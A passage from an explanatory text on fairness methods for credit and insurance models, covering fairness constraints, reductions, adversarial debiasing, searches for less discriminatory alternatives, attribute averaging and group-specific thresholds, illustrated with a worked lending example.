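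For linear models this is a convex problem, so a computer can reliably find a model with the lowest training loss possible for its type at that covariance. This doesn't guarantee any particular approval rates. Zero covariance and equal approval rates don't imply each other, because one group can sit much further from the boundary than the other even when the lender approves the same share of both. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed a link between covariance and approval rates only in experiments.

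The lending example shows how the two can differ. If the distance is the value of a loan, the high band is at +0.2, the middle band at −0.1 and the low band at −0.4, and the lender approves anyone above zero.

| Change to the distances | Average for A | Average for B | A approved | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −0.10 | 60% | 30% |
| Add 0.2 for everyone in the east | 0.06 | 0.06 | 64% | 62% |
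| Add 0.2 for everyone in the east, then subtract 0.15 from everybody | −0.09 | −0.09 | 60% | 30% |
| Add 1 for high-band easterners only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 60% | 30% |

The last three rows have a covariance of exactly zero. In the second row the constraint does what the developer wanted. In the third row the whole gap is back, though the covariance is unchanged because adding or subtracting a constant moves both averages equally. In the fourth row the model meets the constraint by giving even better scores to people it would have approved anyway.

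Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) identified both problems in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They proved that the constraint ignores the model's constant term, and they found that complex models meet it by changing the distances of a few selected people. When they trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 census records, tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in favourable decisions. Tightening it reduced the gap only when they forced the model to be simpler.

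A later paper, *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), attributes part of the problem to using an unbounded quantity as the surrogate. Distance from the decision boundary can grow indefinitely, so a few extreme scores can offset many refusals. A bounded surrogate, such as an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, can differ from the true gap only by a limited amount.

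Lohaus and colleagues proposed a different repair. The developer trains a series of models with a one-sided penalty, varying its strength so that the models go from favouring one group to favouring the other. Under some technical conditions the gap changes continuously along the series, so the developer can search for a setting in between where there is no gap. The resulting model is fair up to sampling error, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small covariance.

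Sampling error is a problem for small groups, whichever constraint the developer uses. In Zafar and colleagues' census test with several racial categories, the category "Other" made up 0.8% of the data. That was too little to estimate its covariance well, and the group's rate of favourable decisions didn't reach parity.

Their error-rate version applies the same idea to the people the model misclassifies, to equalise false positive or false negative rates. It is harder to solve, and their method does not guarantee the best solution. On synthetic data, Zafar and colleagues found that withholding the attribute at prediction time lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with methods that used it. They also trained a model on 2,639 records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. The constraints cut the difference between Black and white defendants' false positive rates from 18 points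 to 3, and the difference in false negative rates from 30 points to 11. A gap remained even though this model used race as an input, and Zafar and colleagues attributed it to the small dataset.

One variant suits the American idea of a less discriminatory alternative. The developer fixes how much accuracy to give up and minimises the covariance, rather than fixing the covariance and maximising accuracy. If the developer gives up no accuracy, the result is the model with the smallest covariance among those that fit the training data as well as the original. The developer can also forbid the new model to refuse particular people whom the original approved. In Zafar and colleagues' tests, this restriction protected the favoured group but gave lower accuracy for the same ratio of favourable rates.

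### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues constrain the decisions themselves, rather than a stand-in such as distance from the decision boundary. Their method accepts any rule the developer can write as a linear inequality on group rates. The four-fifths ratio can be written this way, as 0.8 × (group A's approval rate) − (group B's approval rate) ≤ 0.

They treat training as a game between two players. The learner chooses a model, and the other player sets a price for breaking the constraint. The game starts with equal prices, and each round has three steps:

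1. The learner adds the current price to the cost of each decision in the training data and trains the model that minimises total cost. Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples will do.
2. The second player checks the constraint on the training data and raises the price if the model breaks it, or lowers the price if there is room to spare.
3. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing strategy.

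The final classifier is the average of the models from all the rounds. To decide about a person, it picks one of those models at random.

For the lender, the price works as a bonus for each approval in B and a charge, four-fifths as large, for each approval in A. The model doesn't receive a new applicant's group, so the learner can only use the average of the two for people with the same features. Of the 180 middle-band easterners, 160 belong to B. With a bonus of 0.125 and a charge of 0.10, approving one of them brings in 0.1 on average, which exactly cancels the 0.1 the lender loses on a middle-band loan.

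If the penalty is any lower, the learner approves only the high band, and the ratio is 0.5. If it is any higher, the learner adds all 180 middle-band easterners, and the ratio is 0.97. The rounds switch between these two models, and the share that includes the middle-band easterners settles at five in eight. The lender then approves 62.5% of A and 50% of B, exactly four-fifths, and expects a profit of 78.75. That is 2.25 less than it would earn by selecting middle-band applicants from B directly, and 18.75 more than by approving the high and middle bands for everyone.

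The random choice is awkward to explain to customers, because two neighbours in the middle band with identical records each have a five-in-eight chance of approval, and one may get the loan while the other doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a way to search for a single fixed model, which may be less accurate or break the constraint slightly. The lender's most profitable fixed rule that satisfies the ratio approves all 180 people and earns 72.

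The method has the best guarantee of the four. With high probability, the classifier's error on new people is close to the lowest possible under the constraint, and it breaks the constraint by only a small margin. The margin for each group typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from that group, so the margin for a group with 100 examples is about ten times as wide as for a group with 10,000. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, recommend checking every combination of attributes, because a model can treat men and women equally and two races equally while treating the women of one race unfairly. Combining attributes leaves fewer examples in each group, which widens the margins. Two sexes and five racial categories already make ten groups.

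Yang and colleagues also showed that the best possible attribute-blind classifier compares each person's chance of a good outcome with a cut-off that depends on how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group. The lender's game leads to the same kind of rule, with a lower cut-off in the east. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats an attribute-aware model as the special case in which the probability of belonging to each group is always 0 or 1. The better the features predict group membership, the closer a blind model can come to matching an aware one.

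Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on four datasets, with the attribute as a feature in every model. It generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds.

### Adversarial training and learned representations

Neural networks allow another approach. According to *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), adversarial debiasing, from Zhang and colleagues, trains a classifier for accuracy while reducing an adversary's ability to determine the protected attribute from the classifier's output. The adversary is a second model, which the developer trains at the same time on the same people. The classifier's training objective penalises outputs from which the adversary guesses the group correctly. The developer needs the attribute during training to check the adversary's guesses, and discards the adversary afterwards.

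Suppose the adversary sees only whether the lender approved each person. Under the high-band rule, its best strategy is to guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, which is right for 650 of the 1,000. With two equal groups, the accuracy of the best strategy is 50% plus half the gap in approval rates. If the lender also approves the middle-band easterners, the gap is 2 points and the best accuracy is only 51%. The gap could therefore be calculated exactly from a perfect adversary's accuracy. A real adversary is a trained model that may predict group membership poorly, so its failure doesn't prove that the gap has closed.

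The evidence on how well this works is mixed, and the same model can look fairer or less fair depending on the measure. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) compares ways of adapting an existing image model to new tasks, including recognising black hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On that task, ordinary training scored 0.966 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks the right images first, with a gap of 0.015 between groups. Adversarial training lowered the score to 0.943 and widened the gap to 0.032. On a second measure, which puts more weight on finding the positive cases, adversarial training narrowed the gap from 0.017 to 0.010.

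The adversary can also be trained on a model's internal description of a person instead of its final output. An encoder turns the original features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, and training penalises the encoder when the adversary can predict the group from them. If the representation carried no information about the group, every classifier built on it would satisfy demographic parity, even if the team building it never had the attribute. A company could therefore encode its data once and share the result.

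That guarantee requires hiding the group completely, which discards useful information when legitimate predictors differ between groups. From the lender's credit band alone, an adversary can guess the group correctly 65% of the time. To hide the group, the encoder would have to blur the bands, for example by giving middle-band easterners the same code as the high band, and so lose information about repayment.

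In practice, a model often still encodes the protected attribute after a fairness intervention. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) reports attempts to infer a protected attribute from classifiers trained on CelebA. The intervention reduced a measure of unequal errors from 21.7 to 5.6, and accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5%. An attacker who saw only the model's prediction scores inferred the attribute correctly 56.5% of the time before the intervention and 47.5% after it. With access to the model's internal representations, the attacker was right 83.4% of the time before and 82.9% after.

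Group information left in the representation may not matter to a lender that uses only the final answers. But if another team trains a new classifier on the representation without fairness constraints, that classifier can use the group information and the gap may reappear. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) tests for this by discarding the fair classifier, freezing the representation, training a new unconstrained classifier on it and measuring the gap again. Anyone who shares a "fair" representation should run the same test, because the original classifier's gap doesn't show how large the gap would be for a new one.

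### Wrong labels and changing populations

All four methods learn from recorded group labels, which are sometimes wrong or missing. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that separates group information from the rest of an image model's representation, and tests it with poor training labels. Ordinary training on CelebA left a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points.

| Problem with the group labels | Gap after FairSplit |
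|---|---|
| 10% missing | 21.8 points |
| 30% missing | 28.0 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |
| 30% wrong | No improvement on ordinary training |

Missing labels did much less damage than wrong ones. Shuffling the labels also removed the whole benefit, which confirms that the improvement came from the attribute. The damage from wrong labels is discouraging for a lender that has to estimate race, because guessing race from district is wrong for 20% of people, a rate between the two tested. A lender might do better to ask a sample of customers their race and leave the other labels blank, provided the people who answer resemble those who don't.

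A changing population is harder to deal with, because a training-only method relies on how the other features relate to the group, and that relationship can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the lender approves the high band and all middle-band easterners, which gives approval rates of 64% for A and 62% for B. Over the next few years rents rise in the east, and the eastern middle band goes from 20 people in A and 160 in B to 60 in A and 100 in B. Each band still has the same number of people from each group, and everyone repays as often as before. The same model now approves 72% of A and 50% of B. The gap has grown from 2 points to 22, and the ratio of B's rate to A's has fallen to 0.69.

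None of the guarantees covers this case. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers new people from the same population as the training data, and the covariance constraint holds only on the training set. The developer can retrain, and *ABCinML* (2022) adapts reweighing to retraining by calculating the weights separately for each batch of data. But that requires group labels for every new batch, and a lender that deleted the attribute after training would still be reporting 64% and 62%.

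## Choosing among models and averaging the attribute out

Reweighing, fairness constraints and adversaries all use group membership to change how a model learns. A developer can also train many models in the ordinary way and search among them for a less discriminatory alternative. US lenders have done this for years because the practice grew out of a legal test.

### The legal test behind the search

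A disparate impact case has up to three steps: the plaintiff shows the impact, the defendant shows a business need for the practice, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court described the last step almost in passing in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a ruling that made these cases harder to win. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law was unclear on that date too. Some courts want an alternative to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. Lending cases offer little help, because regulators' cases usually settle before anyone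 seriously argues about alternatives (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*).

Black, Koepke and colleagues think the company should have to search for less discriminatory models before it deploys one. For almost any prediction problem, a developer could build many equally accurate models that make mistakes about different people. If a reasonable effort would turn up an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, it makes little sense to call the original "necessary". The company can also search much more easily than a rejected applicant, who lacks the data and modelling tools.

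Their main case is Upstart, an online lender that voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then searched combinations of input features and model settings and identified several alternative models whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach because it considered the accuracy loss unacceptable. The work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. A duty on the company would have saved time but would not have settled how much accuracy a lender must give up.

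The CFPB removed the effects test in 2026, which weakened the case for such a duty in ordinary consumer credit. Employers and mortgage lenders still face all three steps.

### Why equally good models differ

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants can't see the credit bands and has to infer them from bank statements. It trains two scorecards. With either one, it would wrongly refuse 40 high-band applicants and wrongly approve 40 middle-band applicants.

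| | Scorecard 1 | Scorecard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-band applicants refused | 40 from B | 40 from A |
| Middle-band applicants approved | 40 from A | 40 from B |
| Group A approved | 340 (68%) | 260 (52%) |
| Group B approved | 110 (22%) | 190 (38%) |
| Ratio of B's rate to A's | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Profit | 78 | 78 |

A lender that looks only at profit has no reason to prefer either. A free improvement is possible because the model makes errors. If the lender could place everyone in the right band, it would earn 90, and any change to the high-band rule would cost money.

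### How lenders search

A thorough search has five steps:

1. Split past applicants into training, evaluation and test sets, with group membership (recorded or estimated) for the last two.
2. Train many candidates without the attribute, varying the random seed, the sample of records, the features or the settings.
3. Discard candidates that perform too poorly.
4. Measure the gap on the evaluation set and pick the candidate with the smallest.
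5. Measure the winner again on the test set, because it may just have been lucky.

Most lenders do much less. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Most of those who described a method said their firm removes one feature at a time, retrains, and checks whether the gap shrinks. That would not help the lender in the running example, because dropping the district changes no decisions and dropping the credit band leaves almost no basis for lending decisions. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) goes further by searching across model types as well as within one, using mortgage lending as its case study.

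Most disagreements arise at the third step. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that institutions use: performance within one or two percentage points of the current model, within the current model's confidence interval, or better than an earlier version of the system. One person Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed described modellers who would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on a standard measure because the baseline scored 0.50. The same person asked why firms that let a model decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to narrow a gap between groups. Executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team.

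The choice of performance measure can matter more than the tolerance. The high-band rule makes the right decision for 700 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, counting a repaid loan or a refused defaulter as right. Approving the middle band as well, where 60% repay, raises that to 760 and cuts the gap from 30 points to 10. So if the lender had told a court that its goal was accuracy, it would have a less discriminatory alternative that is also more accurate, but if its goal is profit, the same policy reduces its earnings by a third.

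Some lenders also worry about searching too extensively for a less biased model. One bank gives its modellers a tool that reports bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how often they may use it, because someone who ran 150 versions through it could infer the demographic information. The worry has some substance, because with enough candidates, picking the model with the smallest gap becomes hard to distinguish from training a model to have a small gap.

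### What searches find

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a very simple search. They retrained the same type of model 100 times, with a new random seed or a new sample of the training records, and picked the one with the smallest gap in favourable decisions on evaluation data. Then they compared it with the average of the 100 on fresh test data. These are the results on US census records, where the task is to predict high income:

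| Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the pick had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

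Utility is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. The gains were real but small, and for logistic regression they came with a tradeoff. The search produced no significant improvement on a German credit dataset, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with.

Black, Koepke and colleagues suggest that if a company found a fairer model and rejected it, that model could be evidence against the company. But even an honest search of this kind rejects 99 models, and with random forests at least one of them is usually fairer than the chosen one on new data (last column). Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that courts should punish companies for considering and rejecting such a model.

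Critics of the duty also object that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The developer decides what a given reduction in the gap is worth and stops when one more model would probably not repay the cost of training it. After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

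1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk the developer accepts that the bound is wrong. With δ at 5%, the bound is 44% after 10 models and 7.4% after 100. The next model can't shrink the gap by more than the whole gap, so if the best of 100 models has a gap of 10 points, the expected gain from another is at most 0.74 points. A company could show this calculation to a court. It assumes that every training run is an independent draw from the same procedure, so it doesn't cover a developer who uses each candidate to decide how to build the next.

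Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on census and mortgage data. The gaps in the most and least disparate models often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point. Training one cost a tiny fraction of a cent. The 20-point spread is much bigger than the gains in the table above partly because it measures the distance between the two extremes. The models also learned from samples of only 3,000 records, and the researchers expect less variation in commercial lending, where a dataset may hold millions.

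Gillis and colleagues replace the random search with an exact one. Their program searches for the linear classifier with the smallest gap between groups that refuses no more good applicants and approves no more defaulters than the lender's current model. It either finds such a classifier or proves that no linear one exists. They also prefer a single fixed model to the randomised classifier that the reductions method produces, because a refused applicant could keep reapplying to a randomised classifier until approved.

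The 18 audits covered three datasets, two types of baseline model and three lending conditions. A less discriminatory alternative turned up in all 18, and in 15 the gain held on fresh data. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, the gap in wrongful refusals fell from 13.9 points to 3.3, but the two groups were people with thin and fuller credit files, and credit file thickness is not a protected attribute. The German credit results look too good. In one audit the lender's model refused 36% of the people who would have repaid, and the alternative refused none of them. With only 200 records in the audit sample and 56 features, the program had probably overfitted to those particular people.

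Laufer and colleagues see this as a general problem for courts. Given enough flexibility, a plaintiff can nearly always construct a model that looks more accurate and less disparate on existing data. Developers guard against this by testing on held-out data, but by the time of a trial there may be none left. Laufer and colleagues therefore say an alternative model should count only if one could reasonably expect it to do better on future applicants.

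They also examine two defences that companies might raise. The first, that equalising approval rates must reduce profit, is true of a nearly perfect model. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would earn 198, and equalising approvals by refusing 60 good applicants from A would reduce this to 180. For any profit below 180, some rule with no gap earns just as much, and the lender earns only 90. But that rule relies on knowing which middle-band applicants will repay, which the lender can't tell from the bands. The result refutes the claim that no fairer rule could exist, but it doesn't show how to find one.

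The other defence is that searching for a less discriminatory model takes too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is intractable in general, but that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently find one very close to it. The defence therefore fails if the law requires only a meaningful improvement.

Plaintiffs face more basic obstacles, since they usually can't see the company's model or training data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a kind of evidence that takes fewer resources to produce. They derive a formula for how the best trade-off between prediction error and the approval gap changes with the size of the model and the amount of data. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models on a small sample of the company's training data,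 fits the formula, and extrapolates to a model as large as the company's. If the company's model is far from the resulting trade-off curve, better alternatives exist. The plaintiff would also need some test data and estimates of how large the company's model and training set are.

Cen and colleagues have tested this only on synthetic data. It also may not satisfy a court, because a curve can indicate that a better model exists without producing one, and Black, Koepke and colleagues explain that an alternative can't be hypothetical.

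### Replacing the attribute with its average

A search among models reduces the gap only as far as the candidates allow. Averaging out the protected attribute instead aims to stop other features from acting as proxies for it.

Suppose an insurer expects claims of 100 a year from each woman and 140 from each man. Half of its customers are women. Half work in an occupation that is 90% women, and the rest in one that is 10% women, but occupation itself has no effect on claims. An EU insurer may not charge by sex since the Test-Achats ruling. If it simply drops sex from the model, the model learns the average claims in each occupation:

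- 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = 104 where most workers are women
- 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 140 = 136 where most are men

A woman in the second occupation now pays 36 more than she costs because her colleagues are men. Averaging avoids this. The insurer first fits the model with sex included, which gives an estimated effect of 40 for sex and none for occupation. It then prices everybody as if they were half woman and half man, so the premium is 120 in both occupations. Total premiums are the same as before.

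The two approaches differ only in their weights. Here f(x, d) is the expected cost of someone with features x and sex d:

- Dropping sex: price(x) = sum over d of P(d | x) × f(x, d)
- Averaging sex out: price(x) = sum over d of P(d) × f(x, d)

P(d | x) is the probability of each sex given the person's occupation, so a model that omits sex in effect infers it from occupation. P(d) is each sex's share of the whole population and is the same for everyone.

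Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for features such as postcodes and credit scores, which predict outcomes but also correlate with race or sex. They illustrated it with the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which identifies unemployed people likely to run out of benefits. They argue that averaging removes the proxy effect with less loss of accuracy than the usual approach of banning such features.

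To see why, suppose that the mostly male occupation is also more dangerous and adds 30 to anybody's expected claims.

| Pricing rule | Price, mostly women | Price, mostly men | Average paid by women | Average paid by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop sex | 104 | 166 | 110 | 160 |
| Drop sex and occupation | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Average sex out | 120 | 150 | 123 | 147 |

Averaging keeps the 30 that the job really adds and removes the rest. Men still pay 24 more on average, because more of them do dangerous work.

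Averaging sex out can also widen the price gap between men and women. If expected claims were 40 lower in the mostly male occupation instead, dropping sex from the model would give prices of 96 for that occupation and 104 for the other, and women would pay about 6 more than men on average. With sex averaged out, the prices would be 80 and 120, and women would pay 32 more. The gap is smaller when sex is dropped because men's higher claims then offset most of the discount for their safer occupation.

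In 2022 Mathias Lindholm and other insurance mathematicians extended the idea to models of any form and called the result the discrimination-free price. They also dealt with the problem that these prices may not cover total claims when sex affects costs more in some occupations than in others. Suppose men in the mostly male occupation cost 200 and everyone else costs what they did at the start. Averaging gives prices of 120 and 150. With 1,000 customers in each occupation, the insurer collects 270,000 and pays out 294,000, so it has to raise every price by about 9%.

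An insurer needs to know customers' sex to fit the first model. Lindholm and colleagues later designed a neural network that can learn from data in which only some customers have disclosed the attribute. This would help lenders short of race data more than it would help an insurer.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz propose several ways to deal with proxy discrimination in the *Iowa Law Review*. One proposal, which is close to averaging, would require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

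*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) presents a recent variant for models that are already trained. The method scores each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two scores. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of the person's group, but the model must have the attribute as an input. It gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, so if 80% of the insurer's customers were women, it would still charge 120, although average claims would be 108.

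The tests of averaging used three public datasets and three types of model. Accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the original. For logistic regression on the census records, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell from 18.7 points to 11.6, but for a random forest it only fell from 19.3 to 18.4. The comparison leaves out a model trained without the attribute, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from averaging and how much from no longer using the attribute directly.

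Arévalo and Oliva prove that their method gives demographic parity if the other features are unrelated to the attribute, which is rarely true. They also claim that the remaining gap in error rates is at most half the average change in the model's score when the attribute flips. This can't be right, because an attribute-blind model's score never changes when the attribute flips, so its gap would have to be zero. The lender's high-band rule is attribute-blind, yet it approves 75% of the expected repayers in A and 45% in B.

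Averaging would not change the lender's approval rates. Within each credit band the groups repay equally often, so a model fitted with group membership learns no effect for it. Middle-band easterners, whom reweighing moved up to a score of 0.65, stay at 0.60, and the lender still approves 60% of A and 30% of B. Averaging would change the scores if the lender had recorded repayment differently for the two groups, for instance if staff had given late payers in A more time before declaring a default. The model would then learn an effect for group, and averaging would keep the model from attributing that effect to district. But B would still have fewer applicants in the high band.

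## The case for using the attribute at prediction as well

Averaging the attribute out leaves the lender approving 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and the attribute-blind methods that do narrow the gap have to work through the district. Supporters of attribute-aware models see this as roundabout. They argue that a lender that wants to approve more people from B should use group membership openly, because this costs the lender less and outsiders can check it. They also argue that some models need to know a person's group to predict accurately for that person, which matters even to people who don't care about the gap.

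### When the same number means different things

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Men have more muscle on average, so the same creatinine level suggests healthier kidneys in a man than in a woman. Under the equation that US kidney specialists have recommended since 2021, a 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre has an estimated kidney function of 74 if male and 55 if female. A result that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. An equation that ignored sex would miss some sick women, or label some healthy men as sick.

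Something similar could happen in credit. Suppose that 75% of B's middle band repaid and only 50% of A's, perhaps because credit records leave out rent payments that B's members make more reliably. A lender that pools the two groups finds that 200 of the 300 people in the band repaid, or 67%, and refuses them all. If it knows each applicant's group, it approves B's middle band and refuses A's, which raises its profit from 90 to 100 and B's approval rate from 30% to 70%. A lender using a blind model could recover part of this gain by approving the middle band only in the east, for a profit of 94, but it would lend to 20 people from A who are poor risks and refuse 40 from B who are good risks.

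*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2018), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, takes this idea further by proposing a separate model for each group. The developer uses any ordinary training algorithm to produce several candidate models per group, each approving a different number of people. The developer also defines a single loss that penalizes both errors and the gap between groups, and a search picks the combination of one candidate per group that minimizes it. Because a small group has few records to learn from, the method can also train that group's model on records from other groups, giving them less weight.

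How often a feature predicts differently across groups is an empirical question. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, suggest that stable housing might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. A model that includes race can correct for this. But when they added race to their model of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, its predictions did not improve. The argument for including the attribute is strong for creatinine, but a lender would have to test it on its own data.

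### One score, two cut-offs

Applicants in the same band are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, so knowing the group does not improve the lender's predictions, but it does make the approval gap cheaper to narrow. If the lender approves everyone in the high band and 140 of B's 200 middle-band applicants, it approves 60% of A and 58% of B. Each extra loan loses 0.1, so profit falls by 14, to 76. The cheapest blind policy with the same two-point gap costs 18. It approves all 180 middle-band easterners, and 20 of those loans go to A, which partly offsets the effect of the other 160 on the gap.

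Now suppose the lender can make only 450 loans, the number it makes under the high-band rule, so each extra loan to B means one fewer to A. Using the attribute, it moves 70 loans from A to B, each time replacing a loan worth 0.2 with one that loses 0.1. It then approves 46% of A and 44% of B, for a profit of 69. To reach the same rates without the attribute, it would have to refuse 90 high-band westerners and approve 90 middle-band easterners, both chosen at random, for a profit of 63. About ten of the high-band applicants it refused would belong to B.

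Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are the cheapest way to meet targets of this kind. They wrote about judges deciding whom to detain before trial, but the reasoning carries over to loans. The value of a decision rule is the average of

d × (p − c)

where d is 1 if the lender approves the person and 0 otherwise, p is the chance of repayment and c is the break-even point, here 0.7. With no target to meet, the best rule approves everyone whose p is above c, whatever their group. If the lender must approve the same share of each group, the best choice within a group is always the people with the highest p, so each group gets a cut-off wherever that share runs out. The lender then compares the possible shares and keeps the most profitable.

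When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the most profitable lending rule has a cut-off in each group for the chance of repaying, because the lender can improve any rule that passes over better applicants. Suppose a rule approves ten people with a 60% chance of repaying while refusing people from the same group with a 90% chance. Dropping the ten removes four expected defaulters, so the lender can approve 40 of the better applicants and expect the same number of defaulters as before. It then has 30 more loans and expects 30 more people to repay, so profit rises while the false positive rate stays the same.

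The proof assumes that p is accurate and varies finely from person to person. With only three bands, the lender has to pick its 140 people from B's middle band at random. The proof also shows that Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover is optimal only if the developer applies it to the final score instead of to each feature.

The obvious objection is that people with equal scores get different answers. The lender refuses all 100 of A's middle-band applicants and approves 140 people from B with the same chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a race-specific threshold could free a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, which US courts would probably review under strict scrutiny, and they count this in favour of a single threshold. In Broward County, they found that a single cut-off that detained 30% of defendants would detain 40% of Black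 defendants and 18% of white ones. They estimated that equalising the detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people in jail would be people the single cut-off would have released.

Supporters can reply that blind methods also treat equally qualified applicants differently. When the lender approves middle-band easterners, it refuses 120 westerners with identical records, 40 of them from B. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the target and prefers to reach it through training alone, but it doesn't address the objection that the lender shouldn't have a target.

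Separate cut-offs are easier to defend on grounds of openness. Two cut-offs describe the whole adjustment, so a regulator or a refused applicant can see its size and argue about it. In a model trained under a fairness constraint, the adjustment is spread over all the coefficients. Baker's complaint about stealth quotas is partly about this kind of hidden adjustment, although he would be unlikely to welcome an open one. Separate cut-offs also leave the score unchanged, so the lender can still use it to set reserves, and can move a cut-off without retraining the model.

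Group-specific policies also hold up better when people move. In the earlier scenario where rising rents changed who lived in the east, the blind policy's gap grew from 2 points to 22. The group-specific policy would still approve 60% and 58%, because it never used the district. But its adjustments are easy to inspect, which also makes them easy to challenge in court, and Congress banned the most open kind in employment testing in 1991.

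### Equalized odds with a lottery

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among defaulters and the same approval rate among repayers, and a single cut-off per group usually can't achieve both. Approving only the high band means approving 21% of defaulters and 75% of repayers in A, against 7.5% and 45% in B. Approving the middle band as well brings the rates closer (50% and 92% in A, against 47.5% and 85% in B) but doesn't equalise them. Only approving everybody or nobody gives both groups the same rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, solve this by randomising. If the lender gives each high-band applicant from A a 70% chance of approval, it approves 15% of A's defaulters and 52.5% of its repayers, a pair of rates that no fixed cut-off produces. By mixing cut-offs, it can reach any point in a polygon whose corners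 are the pairs that the possible cut-offs produce, from approving nobody to approving everybody. Each group has its own polygon, and the lender can achieve equalized odds at any point that lies in both.

Finding the best such point is a small linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves in seconds. The lender expects 660 repayers, each worth 0.3, and 340 defaulters, each costing 0.7. If x is the share of defaulters it approves and y the share of repayers, it has to

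maximise 198y − 238x, with (x, y) inside both polygons

The best point is x = 15%, y = 52.5%. The lender approves each of A's high-band applicants with probability 70%, all of B's high-band applicants, and each of B's middle-band applicants with probability of about 19%. It approves 42% of A and 37.5% of B and earns 68.25.

That result is unattractive because the lender rejects 90 excellent applicants from A by lottery to lend to 37 or 38 weaker ones from B, and it makes fewer loans overall. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

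Two relaxations reduce the need to randomise. The first is equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues define as requiring only equal true positive rates. A finely graded score then needs no lottery. Our lender, with its three bands, would still draw lots within B's middle band, but nobody from A's high band would lose a loan. The second is to tolerate a small difference in error rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a five-point gap removes the need to randomise. The same tolerance would raise the lender's profit to about 75 and cut its refusals in A's high band from 30% to 11%.

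| Aim | Whom the lender approves | Group A | Group B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | High band | 60% | 30% | 90 |
| Two-point gap in approvals | High band, plus 140 middle-band from B | 60% | 58% | 76 |
| Two-point gap, 450 loans at most | 230 high-band from A; high band and 70 middle-band from B | 46% | 44% | 69 |
| Equal opportunity | High band, plus 150 middle-band from B | 60% | 60% | 75 |
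| Equalized odds | 210 high-band from A; high band and 37.5 middle-band from B, on average | 42% | 37.5% | 68.25 |

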